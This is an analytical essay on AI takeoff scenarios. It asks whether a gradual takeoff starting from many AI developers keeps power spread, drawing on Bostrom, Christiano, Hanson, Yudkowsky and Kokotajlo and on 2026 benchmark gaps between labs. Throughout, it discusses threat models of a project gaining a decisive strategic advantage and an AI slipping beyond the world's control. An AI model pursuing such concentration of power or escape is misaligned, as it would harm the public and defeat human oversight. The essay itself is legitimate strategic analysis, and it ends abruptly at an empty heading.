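# Soft takeoff from a distributed starting point: what it implies for how power is spread among AI projects

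## What does it mean to say that a soft takeoff starts from a distributed world?

A takeoff is the transition in which AI goes from having a minor influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Writers disagree about how long that transition will last and how many companies and states will take part in it. One common view is that it will be gradual and will start from a world much like the present, in which many organisations build AI, some better than others, and none is far ahead of all the rest. This starting point alone does not imply that power will stay spread among those organisations. People who hold this view often conclude that it will, and they may be right, but some of the conclusion's appeal comes from the way writers have used the word "soft".

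### Takeoff, slow and soft

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time between the first machine of roughly human-level general intelligence and one far more capable than all of humanity combined. According to Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These endpoints are hard to locate in practice, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

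In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff by economic growth: world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. A slow takeoff therefore includes several years of growth far above any the world economy has had before it reaches the explosive phase, while a fast takeoff skips those intermediate years.

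Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, rejected the forecast in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly ended the world, so the four-year doubling would never happen. Another view, outside the dispute, is that output will never double within a year.

Christiano's view is often summed up in the slogan that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about 150 years, that implies a transition of between 18 months and 15 years. Most of that range counts as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, so "slow" is relative. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) argues that Christiano's "slow" really means smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one. Writers have not settled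 on shared terms since. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year once AI has automated science. Even on the view she labels slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

Christiano's doubling test doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved. Even if one company produced all the extra output, the world economy could still double over four years before it first doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow. It could count as fast if a hundred evenly matched companies all crossed some threshold in the same month. But Christiano's essay opens with a contrast that conflates speed with the number of organisations. It contrasts a fast takeoff, driven by a breakthrough within a small group, with a slow one, in which a continuous acceleration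 is spread across the broader economy "or a large firm". The mention of a large firm leaves room for a slow takeoff inside a single company.

The word "soft" goes back to a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over what Yudkowsky called a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world can no longer control it. His proposed mechanism was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the improved design to improve itself again. Matthew Barnett, who collected the competing usages in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), notes that one could define a soft takeoff as the negation of a hard one. Since a hard takeoff is both quick and limited to a single AI, its negation covers a single AI slowly, many AIs quickly, and many AIs slowly. The usual picture of a soft takeoff, gradual and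 with many participants, is only the last of these. Hanson argued for the second. He objected to the idea that one project would outgrow the rest of the world, but he thought AI could make the economy double every few months.

### Projects and decisive advantages

An AI project here means a company, state programme or alliance that both develops AI as one unit and can keep its results to itself. A country whose laboratories hide their work from one another therefore contains several projects. They would become one project if the government merged them and kept their combined work secret from outsiders.

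The outcome in dispute is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which one reader of his book paraphrased as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient for complete world domination". The term describes an ability, and Kokotajlo stresses in the work discussed below that whoever has it may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds overwhelming power and multipolar if several hold comparable power.

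Whether an advantage is decisive depends on who holds it. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers argued over whether the United States had a decisive advantage while it alone possessed atomic bombs. One thought that it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would not have collapsed over a few cities. Grace commented that the country might have dominated the world this way, but that any small group involved in the bomb project would have found it hard to do so. Similarly, a state that leads in AI might be able to dominate the world where a company inside that state would find it hard.

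### Where the premise comes from, and its two readings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, took up the common picture in 2019. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* he reported hearing, on several occasions, that the older story of a single project whose AI improves itself and outstrips everyone was very unrealistic. He answered that even a gradual takeoff could hand one project a decisive advantage. In January 2021 he published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which he withdrew his main argument because it had confused two ways of measuring a lead. ("DSA" is the usual abbreviation for decisive strategic advantage.)

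A comment under that review states the premise of a distributed start outright. The commenter, who was asking what happens when good ideas get harder to find, listed some "implicit assumptions", beginning with "A soft takeoff starts from something resembling our world, distributed". The commenter did not defend this assumption, and added that the "real work" in the argument came from other assumptions, about how different capabilities compete for resources. Kokotajlo questioned other parts of the comment but not this one.

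Kokotajlo had already gone further in another exchange on the same page, after a reader told him that his mistake left the essay's core claim intact. He agreed that a soft takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage, but thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that a strong automatic force makes such an advantage unlikely to the extent that the takeoff is distributed. He added in brackets that he thought being distributed was a big part of what it means for a takeoff to be soft.

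These two remarks sound alike but make different claims. The commenter described the world when a takeoff begins, which anyone can check by counting projects and comparing their strength. That starting point leaves the outcome open. Twenty projects that begin roughly level may finish that way, or one may pull ahead, or several may merge.

Kokotajlo's bracket concerns the takeoff itself and the meaning of "soft". If a takeoff counts as soft only while progress remains spread over many projects, the claim that soft takeoffs stay distributed becomes very hard to refute. If one company came to do most of the research during a gradual takeoff, a defender of the claim could reply that the takeoff was not soft. This definition doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a gradual transition, starting from the present companies and states, would leave power spread among them, because nobody can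 tell in advance whether the transition will be soft in this sense.

The circularity is only partial. Kokotajlo hedged by writing "a big part", and progress that is spread out during a takeoff is not the same as power that is spread out at the end. He connected the two by arguing that when a leader owes most of its progress to discoveries that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks as the general pace picks up. The definition already includes the condition this argument needs, which is that the leader produces only a small share of the progress.

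The body of his review shows why that condition should not be assumed. He considers a takeoff that lasts several years but in which a single corporation does 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research from the outset, and he judges that this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. Such a takeoff is soft by the Industrial Revolution slogan, which the review uses to define the term, but it barely qualifies under the bracketed remark in the comments. The slogan is the better definition for studying how gradual change affects the balance of power, because it does not fix that balance in advance. "Soft" should then mean only "gradual", and the distributed start should be treated as a separate assumption.

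### Speed, continuity, and distribution at either end

Four properties of a takeoff need separate names. Speed is how fast AI capabilities, or the economy, grow. Continuity is whether progress stays near its earlier trend or jumps away from it. Distribution at the start is how evenly matched the AI projects are when the takeoff begins, and distribution at the end is how evenly matched they are when it is over.

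A takeoff can be both continuous and fast, since a curve can be smooth and very steep. Continuity is also hard to define. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress, but concedes that someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have missed the Industrial Revolution. By that standard, the Industrial Revolution was a break from trend, even though it serves as the model for a soft takeoff.

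The clearest attempt to separate such properties is Martin and Eth (2021), *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk in a single model. Their reference point is high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do, alone or together, almost all the economically relevant mental work that people do. They ask whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI until progress becomes almost vertical. Separately, they ask whether capabilities will jump for some other reason around the time such machines appear, how fast the economy will grow afterwards, and whether the resulting capabilities will be held by many comparably powerful systems or by a few. They then set out where Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and an imagined sceptic stand on each question.

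| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around high-level machine intelligence, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks to months | Doubling over years or longer |
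| Capabilities distributed among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about how widely power will be distributed. Hanson expects an economy that doubles within weeks or months, yet he also expects many comparable systems. So a writer can expect an explosion or very fast growth without expecting concentrated power. Of the three, only the one who predicts a sudden jump also predicts concentration. Martin and Eth explain this link by pointing out that one project will presumably reach the jump first.

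These four opinions show which views people had combined, but they cannot show how the world works. The table omits one combination, in which there is no jump but power still becomes concentrated. Kokotajlo defended that case in 2019. A second table, in Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, includes a row for him that pairs no discontinuity with a decisive strategic advantage. The page calls this pairing "a little weird" and possibly unstable, because a project with such an advantage could probably cause a discontinuity soon afterwards. If so, the order of events would be the reverse of Yudkowsky's, because power would become concentrated first and the jump would result from it.

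Martin and Eth say that takeoff speed does not directly determine how power is distributed. Even in an intelligence explosion, they write, progress could accelerate uniformly, so that no single project has a chance to pull ahead. But speed can matter indirectly. They expect a faster takeoff to accelerate AI research more than the rest of society, which would give rivals and governments less chance to react while a leader extends its lead. They also allow that smooth progress might arrive with only a few leading projects, if high fixed costs keep others out. Their table includes distribution at the end of takeoff but not at the start.

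A takeoff that starts gradually may not stay gradual. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario where AI changes the world step by step until it nears human-level general intelligence, then crosses some threshold and takes off abruptly. The page quotes Eric Drexler, who expects AI to arrive as a collection of specialised services, as saying that any fast takeoff would probably happen in a world where a slow one was already far along. In that scenario, the field is distributed when the gradual phase begins, but it may or may not still be distributed when the abrupt phase arrives.

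A forecast that respects these distinctions presents the link between gradual change and spread-out power as a prediction that could be wrong, and gives reasons for it. For example, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that a slow takeoff "seems more likely" to end with many comparable powers. They pointed to commercial licensing and the time competitors would have to catch up.

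### What exactly is distributed?

Some writers would rather drop speed from the discussion. The researcher Richard Ngo proposed sorting takeoffs along a spectrum, from concentrated in one organisation in one country to distributed across many organisations and countries. Barnett replied in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* that those labels are also too vague, because at least three different things can be concentrated.

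Power over AI can be concentrated in three areas. The first is development, where few actors may build the most advanced models. The second is service provision, where few companies may run those models and sell access to them. The third is control over what AI systems do, which could lie with one government whose orders every major system follows, or with billions of users who each set their own tasks. Barnett regards the three as independent. A handful of developers might license their models to hundreds of hosting companies, or a few hosts might serve a vast public that decides for itself how to use the models. He thought development was becoming concentrated, provision was showing moderately strong signs of the same, and control remained diffuse.

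A commenter objected that the three are linked, because whoever builds or hosts the models can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected this to happen during a takeoff, so diffuse control would last only as long as the owners permitted it. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which has the final say over the servers it rents out if there is a conflict, but gives its customers wide discretion because it depends on their money. He added that contracts and law could protect AI users as they protect bank depositors. He granted that a seemingly decentralised system might turn out to have been under one actor's control all along, such as a government able to nationalise the companies, but he considered that a factual mistake rather than a flaw in the categories.

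This argument successfully defends the categories, but it is less reassuring about a takeoff because it depends on Amazon earning more by renting out its servers than by using them all itself. Martin and Eth expect this to change when growth speeds up. As using AI for further research brings faster returns, a project gains more by using its innovations itself and less by selling them. Control could then become more concentrated within a few years, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

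Barnett's categories also reveal a mismatch in the common picture of a soft takeoff. "Something resembling our world, distributed" is primarily about development, meaning how many projects build advanced AI and how close together they are. A decisive strategic advantage concerns control, as well as military and political power. An argument that infers a spread of power from a spread of developers therefore has to show both that distributed development leads to distributed power and that power stays distributed through the end of the takeoff.

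## How evenly is AI development spread among projects today?

As of early December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable AI models on the market, and the three are nearly level. A larger group of developers, many of them Chinese, follows some months behind. Whether this counts as a distributed starting point depends on how far down the ranking one looks and how one measures the gaps. The evidence mostly concerns who develops AI, which is only one of the three areas where Barnett thought power could concentrate. It also mostly covers released models, and the leading companies have unreleased ones too.

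### Three companies at the frontier

The best-known ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers. Its Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score, with equal weight given to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 on its release on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62. Only four points separated the three companies' best models.

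The lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index passed from one company to another at least four times in eleven months. OpenAI led in January, but so narrowly that The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* called it a three-way tie with Anthropic and Google. In February Google moved four points ahead, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By 7 June Anthropic was first, about a point above OpenAI, according to the copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Google returned to first place on 28 October, and Anthropic replaced it less than three weeks later.

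A ranking on any one day reflects release dates as well as ability. On 27 October Google's best model on the index, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, eight points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place with 59, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported. Google must have had Carbon nearly finished while the ranking still showed Argon.

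The order also depends on who does the testing and how much computing the model uses. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* lists the same model as third on the Intelligence Index, second on a competing composite, the Vals Index, and first on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. Scores also rise when a model spends longer on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. That spread is far wider than the gap between the three leading companies, so their order in any one month is weak evidence of which is really ahead.

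How many developers are at the frontier depends on the cut-off. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come first in any of these rankings from 2026. In October, five developers had a model that led on at least one of the nine benchmarks: those three, Meta (which led on a knowledge-work benchmark) and the Beijing company Moonshot (which led on a coding one). In the June ranking, eight developers were within ten points of the top. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

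### How far behind are the followers?

The June ranking made the field look more crowded than it was. Many of the followers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. On 27 October Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, which widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could already download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

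The change has two likely causes. Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60 per cent of the index, and developers cannot train their models on these, even by accident. The new tests are also harder, so they separate models that all do well on easy ones. In the old index, easy tests and training on test material would each have made the followers look closer than they were.

The gap at the top narrowed. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September. On the new tests in October, the same OpenAI model was one point behind Anthropic's best model. The revised index therefore shows the leaders closer together and the following group further behind them.

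A single score also hides differences between skills. Lambert (2026) objected in April, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that treating the gap as one distance obscures which capabilities the models cover. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, beat every other model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67 per cent. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, where AI agents carry out scientific research tasks, it scored 34 per cent against GPT-6 Astra's 63. If a takeoff depends on AI doing research, the second result matters more, and that is where the followers are furthest behind.

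### Gaps in months

Points on a benchmark have no natural meaning, so analysts also convert gaps into time, usually by looking backwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. The lag is the time between that date and the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had matched that score 3.4 months earlier.

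That figure is easy to misread, because Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by then. The method measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. This equals the leader's clock-time lead, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present position, only if the follower improves as fast as the leaders did.

The difference is visible among the three leading companies. In mid-November the backward-looking method puts OpenAI and Google less than three weeks behind Anthropic, because Claude Fable 5.2, the first model to pass either of their scores, came out after 28 October. But OpenAI had taken about eleven weeks to gain five points, from GPT-6 Astra in early September to GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace it would need another six or seven weeks to close the three-point gap with Fable 5.2. This rough calculation from two releases suggests that the gaps at the frontier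 are weeks or perhaps a couple of months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has the fullest record of the followers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, and its *Open-weight models* collects its successive estimates of how far behind open-weight models are. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own comparison for cybersecurity.

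| Comparison | Period or model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, general capability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general capability | Published October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general capability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
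| Open-weight behind closed, reasoning about images of furniture assembly | Published September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Some of these estimates differ because they compare different things. Open-weight models trail by more in cybersecurity and visual reasoning than in general capability. Within cybersecurity, the gap also depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a four-month-old Anthropic model on narrow tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed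 American models.

Estimates also disagree because of how score gaps are converted into time. Epoch AI gives the open-weight gap since January 2026 as both four months and eight points, but it also finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The mismatch likely arises because models arrive in separate releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models. The lag comes out too short if it is measured from the better of the two and too long if it is measured from the worse one. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each group's releases and measure the time between the lines. A four-month lag is therefore probably near the low end of what the evidence supports.

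It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4 between October 2025 and May 2026, but AISI's cybersecurity estimate fell from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models to 4–7 months for later ones. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the methods.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed" and that their models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, as reported by Business Today (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent. Epoch, by contrast, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have never been less than four months behind.

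Putting both gaps on the same scale resolves part of this conflict. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index, so even a 2.7 per cent gap there would be about four points, or three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Whether a Chinese model has ever led still depends on the measure. But the October results count against near-parity, since the best Chinese open-weight model scored 12 points below the leader when most of the test material was private.

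### Compute and money

Two companies with equal benchmark scores may have very different resources. A benchmark measures what a company's best released model can do, but not how many copies of it the company could run or how many experiments it could do to develop the next one. Estimating those requires knowing each company's share of the world's AI compute, and the public figures are mostly totals. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that capital spending by hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. This total shows that a small group is buying a lot of hardware, but not how evenly that hardware is divided among them.

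Developers with similarly ranked models can also differ in whether they own their compute. Google trains its models in its own data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI have rented much of their compute from cloud companies, including Google. The three developers are therefore not equally independent, even though they are within four points of one another in the rankings.

Investment in AI is very uneven between countries. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford report, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. It also reports 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, a much wider gap than the 2.7 per cent that separates the two countries' best models.

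### Parallel discoveries in cryptography

Parallel discoveries are another kind of evidence about how close two projects are. If a second project reaches a result soon after the first, without copying it, the first cannot have had a long lead in that area. These cases are especially useful when they involve unreleased models, which the public rankings leave out.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies made their discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. If either company had an internal model years ahead of the other's in this kind of mathematics, the other would have been unlikely to make such a discovery in the same period.

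The evidence for closer parity is weaker. The time between the two discoveries would be the most informative number, but the companies are withholding their exact timelines. "Recent months" could cover a gap of a week or of half a year, which is as long as the lag of many Chinese models. The companies also have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. And two models can both succeed at a task even if one does so much more easily.

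The discoveries were also not fully independent. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how its researchers used a model to attack a proposed digital signature scheme and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anyone who read it, at OpenAI or elsewhere, knew that this line of research was producing results. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies also began with much of the same knowledge.

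Published parallel discoveries also tend to make the leading projects look more evenly matched than they are, because of a selection effect. This pair of discoveries became public because both companies made one and chose to announce them together. If only one company had found something, it might have kept quiet, and outsiders would not have seen that evidence of unequal ability.

The statement contains no evidence about Google or the Chinese developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", which suggests they expect others to catch up. Although the two companies are separate projects, a single government can put pressure on both. Both reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. The National Security Agency asked both to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited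 in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

### The field when the premise was written down

Between 2019 and early 2021, when Kokotajlo and his commenter were writing about a distributed start, there were fewer serious developers of general-purpose models than today, and the gaps between them were longer. OpenAI had a long lead in large language models, which became the centre of the field. It presented GPT-3 in mid-2020, and other organisations, including Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel, released models of similar size about a year later. AI research was spread out partly because the leading organisations worked on different problems. Google's sister company DeepMind, for example, was ahead in areas such as predicting protein structures.

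The leading developers now compete over the same kind of model and are weeks or a few months apart. Four of the eight developers near the top of the June 2026 ranking (Anthropic, MiniMax, xAI and DeepSeek) did not exist in 2019. Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached first place within five years, although the cost of doing the same has since risen steeply. In these respects, the commenter's description fits 2026 better than 2021.

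"Many distributed actors" is a fair description of the wider field. At least eight developers were close to the leaders in June, though older tests may have overstated their performance, and Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. The phrase doesn't describe the frontier, which consists of three evenly matched projects in one country. The frontier still satisfies the premise in its minimal form, since no project is far ahead of all the others.

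It is less clear that AI development today meets the condition behind Kokotajlo's later argument, which was that the leader produces only a small share of the progress. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did a sixth of the research that matters, a merger of any two would create a project with about 33 per cent, more than the 30 per cent that Kokotajlo thought would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. Benchmark scores cannot show the real shares, because a company that copies a technique can score as well as the company that invented it.

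## Why would a gradual takeoff keep power spread?

Kokotajlo opens his 2019 essay by paraphrasing a view he kept hearing, which the essay argues against. On this view, technological capability rarely jumps, and a single project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Growth will therefore be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and many projects will share in it, partly by trading and partly by stealing from one another. Any project that gets ahead will face others only slightly less powerful, and they can form a coalition against it.

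Several arguments stand behind this view, and one can fail without the rest. The simplest is about timing.

### The length of a takeoff and the gap between projects

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the length of a takeoff with the time gap between competing projects. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time, and none is ever overwhelmingly ahead.

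Suppose a project leads its rival by six months, and a takeoff multiplies an AI's capability a thousandfold at a constant percentage rate. The leader finishes six months before its rival however long the takeoff lasts, but the takeoff's length affects how capable the rival is by then.

| Length of takeoff | Rival's position when the leader finishes | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
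| One month | Will not start for another five months | 1,000 times |
| One year | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| Ten years | 95 per cent of the way through | About 1.4 times |

To find realistic gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person into space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The average is just over two years, but half of the gaps are four months or less. The size of a gap also depends on what counts as catching up. The 36-month figure for the fusion bomb is based on the first Soviet two-stage bomb, in 1955, but a cruder Soviet device came only nine months after the American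 one.

Bostrom concluded that several projects would very probably go through a slow takeoff in parallel, that a moderate takeoff could involve one project or several, and that two projects would hardly ever be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, so he did not conclude that power would stay spread.

His figures also measure only the gap between first and second place. China was the third country to launch a person into space, 42 years after the Soviet Union, and Britain was the third to build a fission bomb, seven years after the United States. If two leaders are evenly matched, neither has a decisive advantage, but power is still much less spread out than in the common picture of a soft takeoff.

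Bombs and rockets need factories and test sites, so they may be a poor guide to AI. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a better one, and gave the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Academic researchers published its two central ideas in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s but kept them secret. Their lead lasted several years, and nobody outside could have measured it at the time.

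The gaps between today's leading AI companies look shorter than most of Bostrom's. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are weeks or a couple of months apart, all three would go through a one-year takeoff together, and so would Chinese developers four to seven months behind. A one-month takeoff could separate even the three leaders. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson gave his own rough odds on how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He put the chance at about 10 per cent for less than three months, 25 per cent for less than a year and 50 per cent for less than three years. On those odds, the takeoff will probably last longer than the present gaps.

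A takeoff's total length can be misleading, however, if the takeoff speeds up. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, one behind the other. The gap between them widens when the first passes the top and accelerates downhill. In his numerical example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone working on it from outside, and only three more to reach a strong form of superintelligence. It therefore finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlapped for six months.

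The same pattern occurs whenever the final phase, after the crossover, is shorter than the lead. If Bostrom's example lasted ten years with the same proportions, the final phase would last two and a half years, and a rival six months behind would pass the crossover two years before the leader finished. But if the final phase of a ten-year takeoff lasted only three months, a six-month lead would be as large an advantage as in the one-year case. The timing argument therefore needs more than a forecast that AI will change the world gradually for a decade. The final phase has to be slow too, or the projects have to be very close together when it begins.

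### Out-innovating the rest of the world

Hanson's case does not depend on the length of the takeoff. In blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether machine intelligence would speed up growth inside one project or across the whole economy.

Hanson starts from the claim that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining many specialised parts refined by evolution, and software does them by combining modules that programmers have accumulated over decades. Making a system better at mental tasks in general therefore requires improving a great many parts, and most improvements are small and work only in particular contexts. A team that finds one usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets everyone else build on the improvement.

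A project would then find it very hard to overtake the world, because it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and must innovate faster than everyone else combined, including all the teams whose products it could have bought. Using AI to write better software doesn't solve this, because outsiders can do the same and will speed up nearly as much. A project can isolate itself to keep others from using its discoveries, but it then gives up the revenue that would have helped it grow.

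Hanson draws an analogy with industry, which took thousands of inventions, in thousands of places, and thousands of people to operate it. A person in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal might have imagined a blacksmith forging it in his workshop and using it to make everyone in the city submit.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson listed fifteen reasons for doubting that one small team could take over this way. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Among other things, Hanson argued that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress did not come from a few geniuses. He also thought that humans beat other primates mainly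 by sharing culture, which would not have required a much better brain. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited make a weaker case than his confident one-line claims suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Some of this can now be tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013 and judges that Hanson did a little better overall. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulations of human brains, and right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising. Hanson did better on the questions most relevant to the spread of power. He expected AI designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, so improvements to one system would also work in others. Yudkowsky expected designs to stay so different that improvements would remain with whoever made them. Developers have since largely settled on one design,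 a type of neural network called the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text alike.

Hanson was also nearer the truth about hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If so, an unknown team in a basement might have found the right algorithm and overtaken everyone else. But from 2012 to 2020 the compute developers used for training runs doubled about every six months, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes most of the improvement in performance to those increases. The need for so much hardware makes a takeover from a basement implausible. It also shuts out most of the firms that would share in progress in Hanson's broad economy, so it isn't evidence that power would be widely spread.

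Hanson's picture of intelligence as thousands of separately improved parts has held up less well. A single company can train one model that writes essays, translates, programs and answers medical questions, without assembling those abilities from modules bought from specialists. In his 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3's generality among the developments that had refuted Hanson. That is largely fair as a point about how general ability arises.

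GPT-3 is less damaging to Hanson's conclusion that improvements spread. OpenAI built it on the transformer, which Google researchers had invented and published in 2017, and trained it on text that millions of other people had written. Other organisations had models of similar size about a year later. The record so far therefore supports his conclusion, although one project's ability to build such a broadly capable system counts against his reason for thinking that improvements must spread.

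Hanson also limited his argument to projects that start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. A company that already does a sixth or a third of the world's important AI research would need a much smaller advantage over its rivals, and the companies at the frontier in 2026 are not small.

### Weaker versions come first

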